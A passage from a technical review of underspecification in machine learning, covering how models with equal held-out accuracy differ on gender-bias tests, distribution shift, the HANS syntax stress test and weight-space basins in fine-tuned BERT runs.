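One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. In the stress test, each model compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". The difference between the two ratings shows which gender the model associates more closely with the profession. For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between these differences and the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. A model whose ratings did not depend on gender would have a correlation near zero.

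The models' gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models agreed with human ratings about equally well on the ordinary similarity test (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). In a second task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, the models' held-out accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of pronoun model, so changing the seed had about as much effect as changing the type of model.

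Held-out performance was only weakly related to gender correlation, with rank correlations of 0.21 for similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. A model can therefore do these tasks well without relying heavily on gender. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns, so the differences did not come from fine-tuning alone. Gender correlation measures how consistently a model's ratings follow the employment figures, not how large the differences in ratings are, so a correlation of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a strong effect on any one sentence.

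To see whether the variation had a pattern, the researchers took 20 models fine-tuned from one checkpoint and looked for the main way their ratings differed. This difference accounted for 22% of the variation in the ratings. Models at one extreme treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "mechanic", as contradictory, while those at the other did not. Fine-tuning the same five checkpoints on a sentence-inference task also gave widely varying scores on HANS, a stress test for reliance on word overlap.

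### Separating real differences from noise

A test set is only a sample, so two models can get different scores on it even if they would be equally accurate on unlimited data. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) developed a way to estimate how much of the variation between runs reflects real differences in accuracy.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, with 10,000 images for testing. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times, varying only the randomness in training. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. But when Jordan divided the test set in half, a run's score on one half hardly predicted its score on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, so most of their advantage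 was luck.

To estimate the real variation, Jordan first calculates how much test scores would vary if a run's mistakes on different images were independent. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n the number of images. With independent mistakes, the variance of the test error would be

(1/n²) × Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

If some runs produce better models than others, mistakes tend to occur together, and the variance in test accuracy is larger than independent mistakes would give. The excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the models' true error rates. On CIFAR-10, independent mistakes would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149, so the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.033 points. When Jordan trained the network for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, this estimate was 0.52 points,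 so the real differences between runs had mostly disappeared by the end of full training.

In a related experiment with longer training, two runs with different seeds still disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Jordan also trained pairs of networks with the same seed, but multiplied a single weight in one network of each pair by 1.001 early in training. These pairs disagreed on 5.14% of the images. It therefore hardly matters which source of randomness researchers vary, because training magnifies even a tiny difference.

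Among images that 30–40% of training runs label "cat", about 30–40% really are cats. Much of the variation in scores between runs on a finite test set follows from this pattern. For tasks with two categories, Jordan proves that the pattern gives a test-score variance of about e/2n, where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test examples, if the real differences between runs are small. With 5% error and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation would be about 0.16 percentage points. Researchers can use this formula to estimate the noise without retraining the model.

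Jordan then fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation in true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Most of the variation for the smaller model, BERT-base, was noise. Choosing the 15% of its runs that scored best on the validation set improved test accuracy by only 0.09 points on average. For BERT-large, nearly all the variation was real, and test accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs. Ordinary validation can detect this training failure, since the worse runs also do worse on held-out data. The failure doesn't explain the gender results, because D'Amour and colleagues' BERT-large models had similar held-out scores.

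Real variation also appears under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five test sets. One of these, ImageNet-V2, closely resembles the original collection, while three of the others differ from it substantially.

| Test set | Estimated standard deviation in true accuracy |
|---|---|
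| ImageNet validation | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The runs really do differ more on the shifted sets, but the differences are still small. On ImageNet-Sketch, a group of 50 runs would typically include two whose accuracies differ by more than one point. A run that did well on one shifted set had little advantage on the others, except for a weak relationship between accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images. Testing a model on one kind of shift therefore gives little evidence about how it compares with the other runs on another kind.

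The same reasoning supports D'Amour and colleagues' largest image results. The ResNet-50 models averaged 19.7% accuracy on 50,000 pixelated photographs. If their mistakes were independent, the standard deviation of their accuracy would be at most 0.18 points. It was 2.4 points, which such noise can't explain. On brightness, the limit is about 0.2 points for both architectures, close to the observed 0.3 and 0.2, so there is little evidence of real differences there.

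### Accuracy on the line

Other experiments suggest that accuracy under distribution shift is quite predictable. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on the shifted data, and the points often lay almost exactly on a line.

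| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new version of the test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |

R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Both axes use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

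A simple case shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs for each class form a cloud centred on yμ, with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ. Now the distribution shifts. The centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ becomes γσ. The new probit accuracy is

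(α/γ) × (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)

The first term is linear in the old probit accuracy, with slope α/γ, and the second moves the model off that line. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 in 100,000 dimensions. But someone who knows the weights can choose Δ to make the second term large, much as D'Amour and colleagues designed a shift to harm one particular network. The theory suggests that accuracy stays predictable when a shift is unrelated to any particular model's weaknesses.

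Miller and colleagues tested another prediction of this theory, that noise should preserve the line better if it varies in the same directions as the images. When they added noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise matched the natural variation in the images.

The line also depends on the training data. Networks trained only on ImageNet could classify CIFAR-10 images without further training, because ImageNet includes the same kinds of object. These networks followed a different line, and their accuracy dropped less on the new test sets.

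Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a similar pattern in how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. When accuracy on the shifted test set is linearly related to accuracy on the original one, agreement is too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. For example, their fitted lines imply that a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet will have about 69% on ImageNet-V2, and that two models that agree on 80% of ImageNet images will agree on about 71% of ImageNet-V2 images.

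Measuring agreement doesn't require correct labels, so researchers can collect unlabelled data from a new setting, fit the agreement line, and use it to estimate accuracy there. Where the pattern held, Baek and colleagues' estimates were within two percentage points of the true accuracy on average. On Camelyon17, where models are tested on tumour images from a new hospital, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely (R² of 0.26 and 0.23). Researchers can therefore treat a poor fit for agreement as a sign, before they label any data, that held-out accuracy may be a bad guide to accuracy in the new setting.

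### How a trend can coexist with scatter

Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, so a strong trend in their results is compatible with large differences among the models of nearly equal quality that D'Amour and colleagues compared.

Suppose accuracy under some shift varies along the line with a standard deviation of 15 points, because the plot includes both poor and excellent models. If each model also deviates from the line by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, R² is 15²/(15² + 2.4²), or about 0.975. The plot looks like a nearly perfect line. But among models with the same held-out accuracy, the line predicts the same result for all of them, and every difference that remains is scatter. Even an R² of 0.996 would leave a scatter of about one point. (These figures ignore the probit scaling.)

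At the other extreme, the true ImageNet accuracy of Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet models had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points, compared with 0.179 on ObjectNet. If each extra point on ImageNet brought one extra point on ObjectNet, differences in true ImageNet accuracy would explain at most (0.034/0.179)², or 3.6%, of the variation on ObjectNet. Noise in the measured ImageNet scores would reduce this to about 0.3%, which is consistent with Jordan's finding that ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation on each of the other test sets. All 1,000 models would appear almost as a single point on a plot like Miller and colleagues'.

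This makes the predictability check in D'Amour and colleagues' procedure less informative than it seems. When held-out scores differ mostly by chance, they will not predict anything, whether or not the pipeline is underspecified. The size of the variation is better evidence of underspecification. If the ResNet-50 models' true ImageNet accuracies varied about as little as those of Jordan's networks, each extra point on ImageNet would have to add roughly 70 points on pixelated photographs to explain the results.

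Held-out accuracy is a good reason to prefer a model that scores 80% on ImageNet to one that scores 60%, at least for shifts like those Miller and colleagues studied. But it helps little in choosing between two models that both score 76%.

### Where the trend breaks down

Some shifts produce large differences between models even in average accuracy. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged on a new one from about 50%, which is no better than guessing between the task's two categories, to 95%. The range stayed wide after they averaged each type of model over ten runs, so architecture and training settings contributed along with the seed. Training on strongly altered copies of the images narrowed the range but did not remove it.

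Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Accuracy on the new hospital differed between the ten original networks even when held-out accuracy was similar, as we would expect from underspecification. But for a given network, further training of the last layer tended to raise held-out accuracy slightly while lowering accuracy on the new hospital.

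This second pattern is a form of structural conflict, which Teney and colleagues call misspecification. It became much clearer when they trained groups of 24 last layers with an extra loss term that pushed them to use different features. Some of these models did better on the new hospital and worse on held-out data than any model from normal training. One dataset can therefore show both kinds of failure, and choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy can make the second kind worse.

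The trade-off is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models from the tenth pass and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical line of models with similar held-out accuracy but different accuracy on the new hospital. They argue that earlier studies missed such trade-offs by comparing too narrow a range of models. They also found inverse trends to some extent on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, which tests whether models identify birds by their backgrounds.

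The choice of models also affects agreement. Lightly fine-tuned copies of a pretrained network may differ too little between runs to show the pattern that Baek and colleagues found. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that the pattern appeared reliably only when each run began with a new random head, the final layer that turns features into an answer. Combining models pretrained on different data could also produce it. Retraining studies that vary some other part of fine-tuning may therefore underestimate how much models can differ.

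In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a misleading feature. When these conditions hold, the upward trend disappears. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the trend, so they conclude that these datasets are poor tests of reliance on misleading features. On this view, accuracy on the line is partly a result of which shifts researchers have chosen to study.

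The trend can also hide failures within a dataset. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted data for examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In a collection of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, such a subset made up about half of the shifted data. In PACS, which tests whether models can recognise objects in drawings, the largest such subset had only 250 of 3,929 images.

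Because the method selects examples that reverse the trend, it will tend to find some by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the examples with one group of models and measuring the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the upward trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. It is less clear what the selected X-rays have in common. One category of lung-lining abnormality appeared in 68% of them, only slightly more than the 61% in the full set.

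Predicting accuracy without labels has similar limits. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared prediction methods and found that they failed when the shift changed the mix of groups in the data and a misleading feature was strongly associated with the correct answer. The methods worked again when PACS was divided by type of object, which creates groups without such a strong association. Agreement between models tracked accuracy well in most of these groups, with rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.92.

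## Fine-tuning runs that match on the test set and differ on syntax

Pixelated photographs can show that two classifiers differ, but not which rules they follow. With sentences, researchers can write test examples on which misreading the grammar in a specific way leads to a specific wrong answer. Much of this work uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) is a standard crowdsourced dataset for the task, with 392,702 training pairs.

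### The HANS stress test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models scored well on MNLI by using heuristics, shallow rules that work on the training distribution but fail outside it. They described three such rules and built a stress test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to detect whether models use them.

| Heuristic | What the model assumes | A mistake it leads to |
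|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken series of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept" |

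HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs on which the heuristic is right and five produce pairs on which it is wrong. A model that relies on the heuristic answers "entailment" every time, so it scores 100% on the first kind of pair and 0% on the second. HANS combines "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single answer, "non-entailment", so random guessing scores 50%.

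Few MNLI training examples contradict these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs on which lexical overlap gives the right answer and only 261 on which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get them right by learning a separate rule about negation. Applying lexical overlap wherever possible would cause errors on less than 0.1% of MNLI pairs, which is six or seven mistakes in a validation set of about 10,000 pairs with the same mix, too few to notice.

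The researchers trained BERT-base and three older kinds of network on MNLI. All four nearly always answered "entailment" on HANS, and in most cases scored below 10% where the right answer was "non-entailment". Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and online workers averaged 76%. The workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so sentence difficulty alone does not explain why the models made most of their errors on the "non-entailment" pairs.

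BERT can learn to avoid the heuristics. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without them. This is evidence against a structural conflict between handling these sentences and doing well on MNLI.

### One hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-base on MNLI. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, with a new classifier layer on top. They differed only in the classifier's random initial weights and the order of the training examples.

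On the MNLI validation set, which was not used in training, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. All 100 runs labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly and 526 incorrectly. Some of the shared mistakes arguably come from wrong labels in the dataset, while others involve counting or everyday knowledge, such as how long a forearm is.

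The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the same 100 runs on each part of HANS.

| Heuristic | Pairs on which it is right | Pairs on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 93–98% | 5–55% |
| Subsequence | 98–100% | 1–14% |
| Constituent | 96–100% | 3–24% |

Accuracy was fairly stable across runs in five of the six categories. All the runs did well where the heuristics work, and all did badly on the pairs that contradict the subsequence and constituent heuristics. Accuracy varied widely only on the pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. This category contains five types of sentence, and the right answer in each example below is "non-entailment".

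| Type | Premise and hypothesis | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | "The senators mentioned the artist"; "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0–66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors"; "The doctors saw the manager" | 4–76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw"; "The banker called the tourists" | 9–67% | 33% |
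| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists"; "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12–72% | 45% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers"; "The senators helped the managers" | 0–4% | 1% |

Chance can't explain these ranges. With 1,000 examples of each type, independent mistakes would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, but the observed standard deviation on subject-object swaps was 17 points. Every run failed on passives, however, so variation between retrained models would not have revealed that mistake.

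Accuracy also varied between runs on some types of sentence pair within the stable categories. In the constituent category, it ranged from 14% to 70% on pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran". The category's average was lower and looked steadier because it included the other constituent types.

### Other models and other stress tests

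Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained eight NLI models ten times each, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa (BERT with more pretraining) and XLNet. They compared how much scores varied between runs on MNLI and on twelve stress tests, adjusting for test set size. HANS scores varied more than MNLI scores for seven of the eight models, and 18 times as much for BERT-large. The largest ratio, 27, was for RoBERTa-large on a test of numerical reasoning. But scores on SNLI-hard, a difficult subset of an ordinary NLI test set, varied about as much as MNLI scores for most of the models.

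Zhou and colleagues calculated how much scores would vary between runs if mistakes on different examples were independent, as Jordan later did for image classifiers. For BERT-base on HANS, the standard deviation would have been 0.10 points, but it was 1.51. On MNLI, it would have been 0.18 points, and it was 0.24.

Most of the tests with the highest variance came from templates or other fixed rules. A run that gets one sentence from a template right tends to get the others right too, so the subject-object test in effect repeats one grammatical question a thousand times. The runs do differ on that question, but a range of 0% to 66% does not mean they would differ as much on varied text. Even on HANS as a whole, Zhou and colleagues found a gap of only about four points between the best and worst runs.

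Stress-test scores also rose and fell during a single run, while MNLI accuracy changed smoothly. Part of the difference between finished models could therefore depend on when training stopped. Zhou and colleagues tested this by using 80% of HANS to choose the best checkpoint from each BERT-base run and the remaining 20% to score it. The average score rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the runs differed almost as much as before, with the standard deviation between them falling only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

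McCoy, Min and Linzen had expected even more variation if researchers also repeated BERT's pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues had pretrained BERT-large five times for their gender study, and they fine-tuned those five checkpoints on MNLI to produce 100 models. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main MNLI test, but their HANS scores varied both within and between checkpoints. MNLI accuracy barely predicted the order of the HANS scores, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

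A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that the pretraining seed accounted for about a sixth of the variation on HANS and about half on a test with misspelled words. These shares are imprecise because there were only five pretraining runs. Scores on different stress tests were mostly unrelated, so a run that did well on HANS did not generally do better on antonyms, negation or numbers.

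### Basins in weight space

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that BERT's loss surface has many equally low points, so small random differences decide where a run ends up. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this idea by averaging the weights of pairs of models from the same 100 MNLI runs.

If two models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the models on the straight line between them have weights

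θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of the two originals. Each point on the line is a complete network, so researchers can measure its loss. If L is the loss on MNLI validation data, the barrier height is the furthest that the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses of the two original models:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

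Averaging can also lower the loss, and this can hide a barrier. Suppose the loss is 0.45 at both ends of the line, 0.38 at a quarter and three quarters of the way along, and 0.43 in the middle. The barrier height is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.45, but the loss still rises and falls between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier height on any part of the line. In this example it is 0.05.

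A basin is a region of weight space in which models can be averaged without a rise in loss. Juneja and colleagues allow a small tolerance, ε. By their definition, a set of models forms a basin if averaging their weights, in any proportions, gives a model whose loss is at most ε above the average of their losses in the same proportions. Earlier studies of image classifiers had found that fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model tend to end in the same basin.

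Juneja and colleagues compared the five MNLI runs that were most accurate on sentence pairs where lexical overlap suggests the wrong answer with the five that were least accurate. Averaging the weights of two good runs or two bad runs worked well, but the loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose between a good run and a bad one. Grouping all 100 runs by their convexity gaps produced two clusters. The table gives each cluster's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

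| | Larger basin (88 runs) | Smaller basin (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation set | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS pairs that contradict lexical overlap | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |

Juneja and colleagues describe the larger basin as syntax-aware and the smaller one as closer to a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Runs in the larger basin were better at detecting when rearranging words changes a sentence's meaning. But they were more likely to make mistakes by following the constituent heuristic, which requires some ability to recognise a clause as a unit.

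The bag-of-words label is only approximate. A model that used only word overlap would fail the constituent examples too, since every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Runs in the smaller basin may have done better on these examples by reacting to individual words such as "unless".

### What the basins explain

Another possible explanation for poor generalisation is sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly in the worst direction. Juneja and colleagues found that sharpness was a poor predictor of accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs, and that a run's position relative to the two clusters was a much better one. Even when they halved the number of examples used to measure the convexity gaps, the correlation between position and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.65. With plain barrier height in place of the convexity gap, the magnitude was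 0.49. Distance between the weights worked about as well as the convexity gap, so it isn't clear that the barriers themselves determine how a run behaves.

A run's basin also explains only a little under a third of the variance on the lexical-overlap pairs, based on the averages and standard deviations in the table. Most of the remaining variance is within the larger basin. None of the twelve runs in the smaller basin scored above about 16%. The best runs, which scored up to 55%, were all in the larger basin, but so were many mediocre runs.

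Juneja and colleagues point out that the clusters also differ in held-out performance. The gap on MNLI is only half a percentage point, but that is two and a half times the standard deviation within the larger basin. Someone who kept only the run with the highest MNLI accuracy would probably avoid the smaller basin without knowing it existed, but would still know little about how the chosen run handled a subject-object swap. Juneja and colleagues nevertheless argue that the clusters reflect different rules rather than general quality, because runs that did better on the constituent pairs tended to do worse on MNLI. They also note that they had to measure accuracy and convexity gaps on the same validation set, which makes the link between the two less certain.

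Juneja and colleagues tested whether runs in the smaller basin simply needed more training. They used another task, QQP, in which a model decides whether two Quora questions are duplicates. They fine-tuned 100 BERT models and measured the convexity gaps at three stages of training. The runs again formed two clusters. Some runs near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, but runs near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. Further training therefore seemed unlikely to move the central runs out of their cluster.

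The gap between the clusters was smaller on this task, however. On question pairs with scrambled word order, the average F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, was 0.436 in the larger cluster and 0.424 in the smaller. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 runs fell outside the main cluster, and it did better than all the others on unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

The barriers appear on straight paths, but Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between good and bad MNLI runs along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. The loss on the lexical-overlap pairs rose to peaks along these curved paths, so they pass through models that fit MNLI well and generalise badly. The near-optimal set therefore contains many poor models close to the good ones, yet gradient descent still found good ones.

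The untrained classifier may help send runs into different basins. In one variant of the experiment, Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Training only this layer is a convex problem, so all the runs should reach about the same solution and begin full fine-tuning from about the same place. The convexity gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. But accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs changed only slightly, which is another sign that basins are only part of the explanation.

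Pretraining matters too. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer with a slightly different objective. Its fine-tuned runs did much better on the lexical-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high as those between BERT's runs. A later survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are usually much better connected than models trained independently, and that averaging two models successfully also depends on how far they share internal mechanisms.

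### Where the runs diverge inside the network

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the layers where the runs differ. From the 100 BERT runs, they took the ten that did best on the lexical-overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, and joined the early layers of one model directly to the later layers of another. If the combined network still classifies MNLI pairs well, the second model's later layers can use what the first model's early layers produce.

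Joining models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy, whichever groups they came from. When more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model, joining a good run to a bad one clearly reduced accuracy, while joining two runs from the same group still had almost no effect. A statistical comparison of the layers' outputs also separated the groups only in the later layers.

Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs learn similar, generally useful features in their early layers, and that a heuristic or a more grammatical rule emerges only in layers near the end. This fits with all the runs having started from the same pretrained weights. The test needed only ordinary MNLI sentences, so it could help researchers notice that two models differ before anyone has written a suitable stress test. But Brown and colleagues chose the two groups by their HANS scores and did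 not try to discover them from the layers alone. They also left the 80 runs with scores in between out of the comparison.

### Larger and newer models

These results come mainly from small models released in 2018 and 2019, so they don't show how much fine-tuning runs of a current language model would differ. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 100-run experiment with a model released since 2025.

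In the closest study of larger models, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on small samples from MNLI and from RTE, another NLI dataset. They then tested the models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. In their main experiment, they trained each model on 16 examples and repeated the training with ten different samples.

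The smallest models did poorly on HANS. Among models with at least 6.7 billion parameters, most runs fine-tuned on MNLI did at least as well on HANS as on MNLI. Results still varied widely between samples, and in some runs HANS accuracy changed abruptly partway through training. For that comparison, Mosbach and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its HANS score. When they chose by MNLI accuracy instead, only the largest models generalised well. Each seed also gave the model a different, very small set of examples, so the variation is not directly comparable with that of the 100 BERT runs.

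*Generalization in NLI* (2021) also found that larger models and longer fine-tuning improve HANS scores. It cites evidence that longer training helps because models take longer to learn the few MNLI examples that contradict the heuristics, and that without these examples the extra training brings no benefit. It notes that published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base models range from 50.0% to 62.5%, so two teams could get quite different results from nominally the same model.

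Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report that ordinary BERT-base models averaged 84.6% on MNLI, with a spread of 0.2 points, and 9.5% on the pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong label, with a spread of 9.8 points. They also edited MNLI sentences to remove cues such as high word overlap and measured how the models' predictions changed. The cues they confirmed had stable effects across three seeds. Runs can therefore depend on the same cue in ordinary sentences and still differ greatly on sentences designed to make that cue misleading.

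Recent work on larger models usually doesn't measure how fine-tuning runs differ on syntax. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests hosted models on MNLI by prompting them, and reports accuracies of 81.5% for GPT-4o and 74.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each is a single finished model, so the results don't show how other runs would have turned out. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares five fine-tuning seeds, but on ordinary benchmarks. The variance was 18.2 on RTE (a standard deviation of about four points) and 0.07 on the much larger QQP.

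*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says that few studies compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and uses three seeds in its own study of cognitive biases. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three pretraining seeds of a standard 3-billion-parameter model differed by 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, and by 0.5 points on average across other tasks.

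## How data and training choose between rules that fit equally well

MNLI contains a few examples that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so BERT's training data favored a better rule at least weakly. Other experiments remove even those examples, so that two rules give the same answer on every training example. Researchers can then study what else leads a model to learn one rule or the other.

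In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on question formation, which means turning an English statement into a yes-or-no question. English speakers do this by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "doesn't", to the front. A model could learn the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or the hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause and is the one English follows.

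In the statement "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary, "does", is also the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" But in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't", which belongs to the clause describing the unicorn. The linear rule therefore gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

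Every example in the training data and the in-distribution test set was ambiguous, like the one about the dogs. The out-of-distribution test set contained only examples on which the rules disagree. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both test sets, while one that follows the linear rule scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Qin and colleagues used a second task, tense inflection, in which a model changes a sentence from past to present tense. "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" becomes "My zebra behind the peacock smiles" whether the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. If "peacock" is plural, a model that follows the nearest noun incorrectly writes "smile".

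### The effect of sentence structure

The question-formation data included a second exercise, in which the model repeated a statement. This exercise never shows which auxiliary to move, so Qin and colleagues could change the statements while leaving the questions just as ambiguous. They trained 50 models with different seeds on each version of the data, and every model scored 100% on the ambiguous test questions.

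The most important factor was whether the repeated statements contained centre-embedded clauses, which separate the main subject from its verb, as "who doesn't sing" does in the unicorn example. In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "the dogs that do wait", so the main subject stays next to its verb.

| Repeated statements in the training data | Behaviour on unambiguous questions |
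|---|---|
| None | No run learned the hierarchical rule |
| All right-branching | No run learned the hierarchical rule, and accuracy was near the 25% expected from guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | Runs consistently favoured the linear rule |
| 10% right-branching, 90% centre-embedded | Stable runs clustered near 0% and near 100% |
| All centre-embedded | Runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule |

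Qin and colleagues explain this by what a model needs to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the word just before a verb is usually enough to determine the verb's form. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of any length can separate the subject from its verb, and a model that represents the sentence as a tree can keep track of both more efficiently. The training loss covered both the original statement and the copy, so a model could not avoid this problem by learning only to repeat words. Once it had learned to find the main clause in statements, it could use the same ability to form questions.

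Small changes in the data had large effects. Far fewer runs learned the hierarchical rule when 1% of the statements were right-branching than when none were. When the statements were otherwise all right-branching, making 1% of them centre-embedded was enough to replace guesswork with a consistent but wrong rule.

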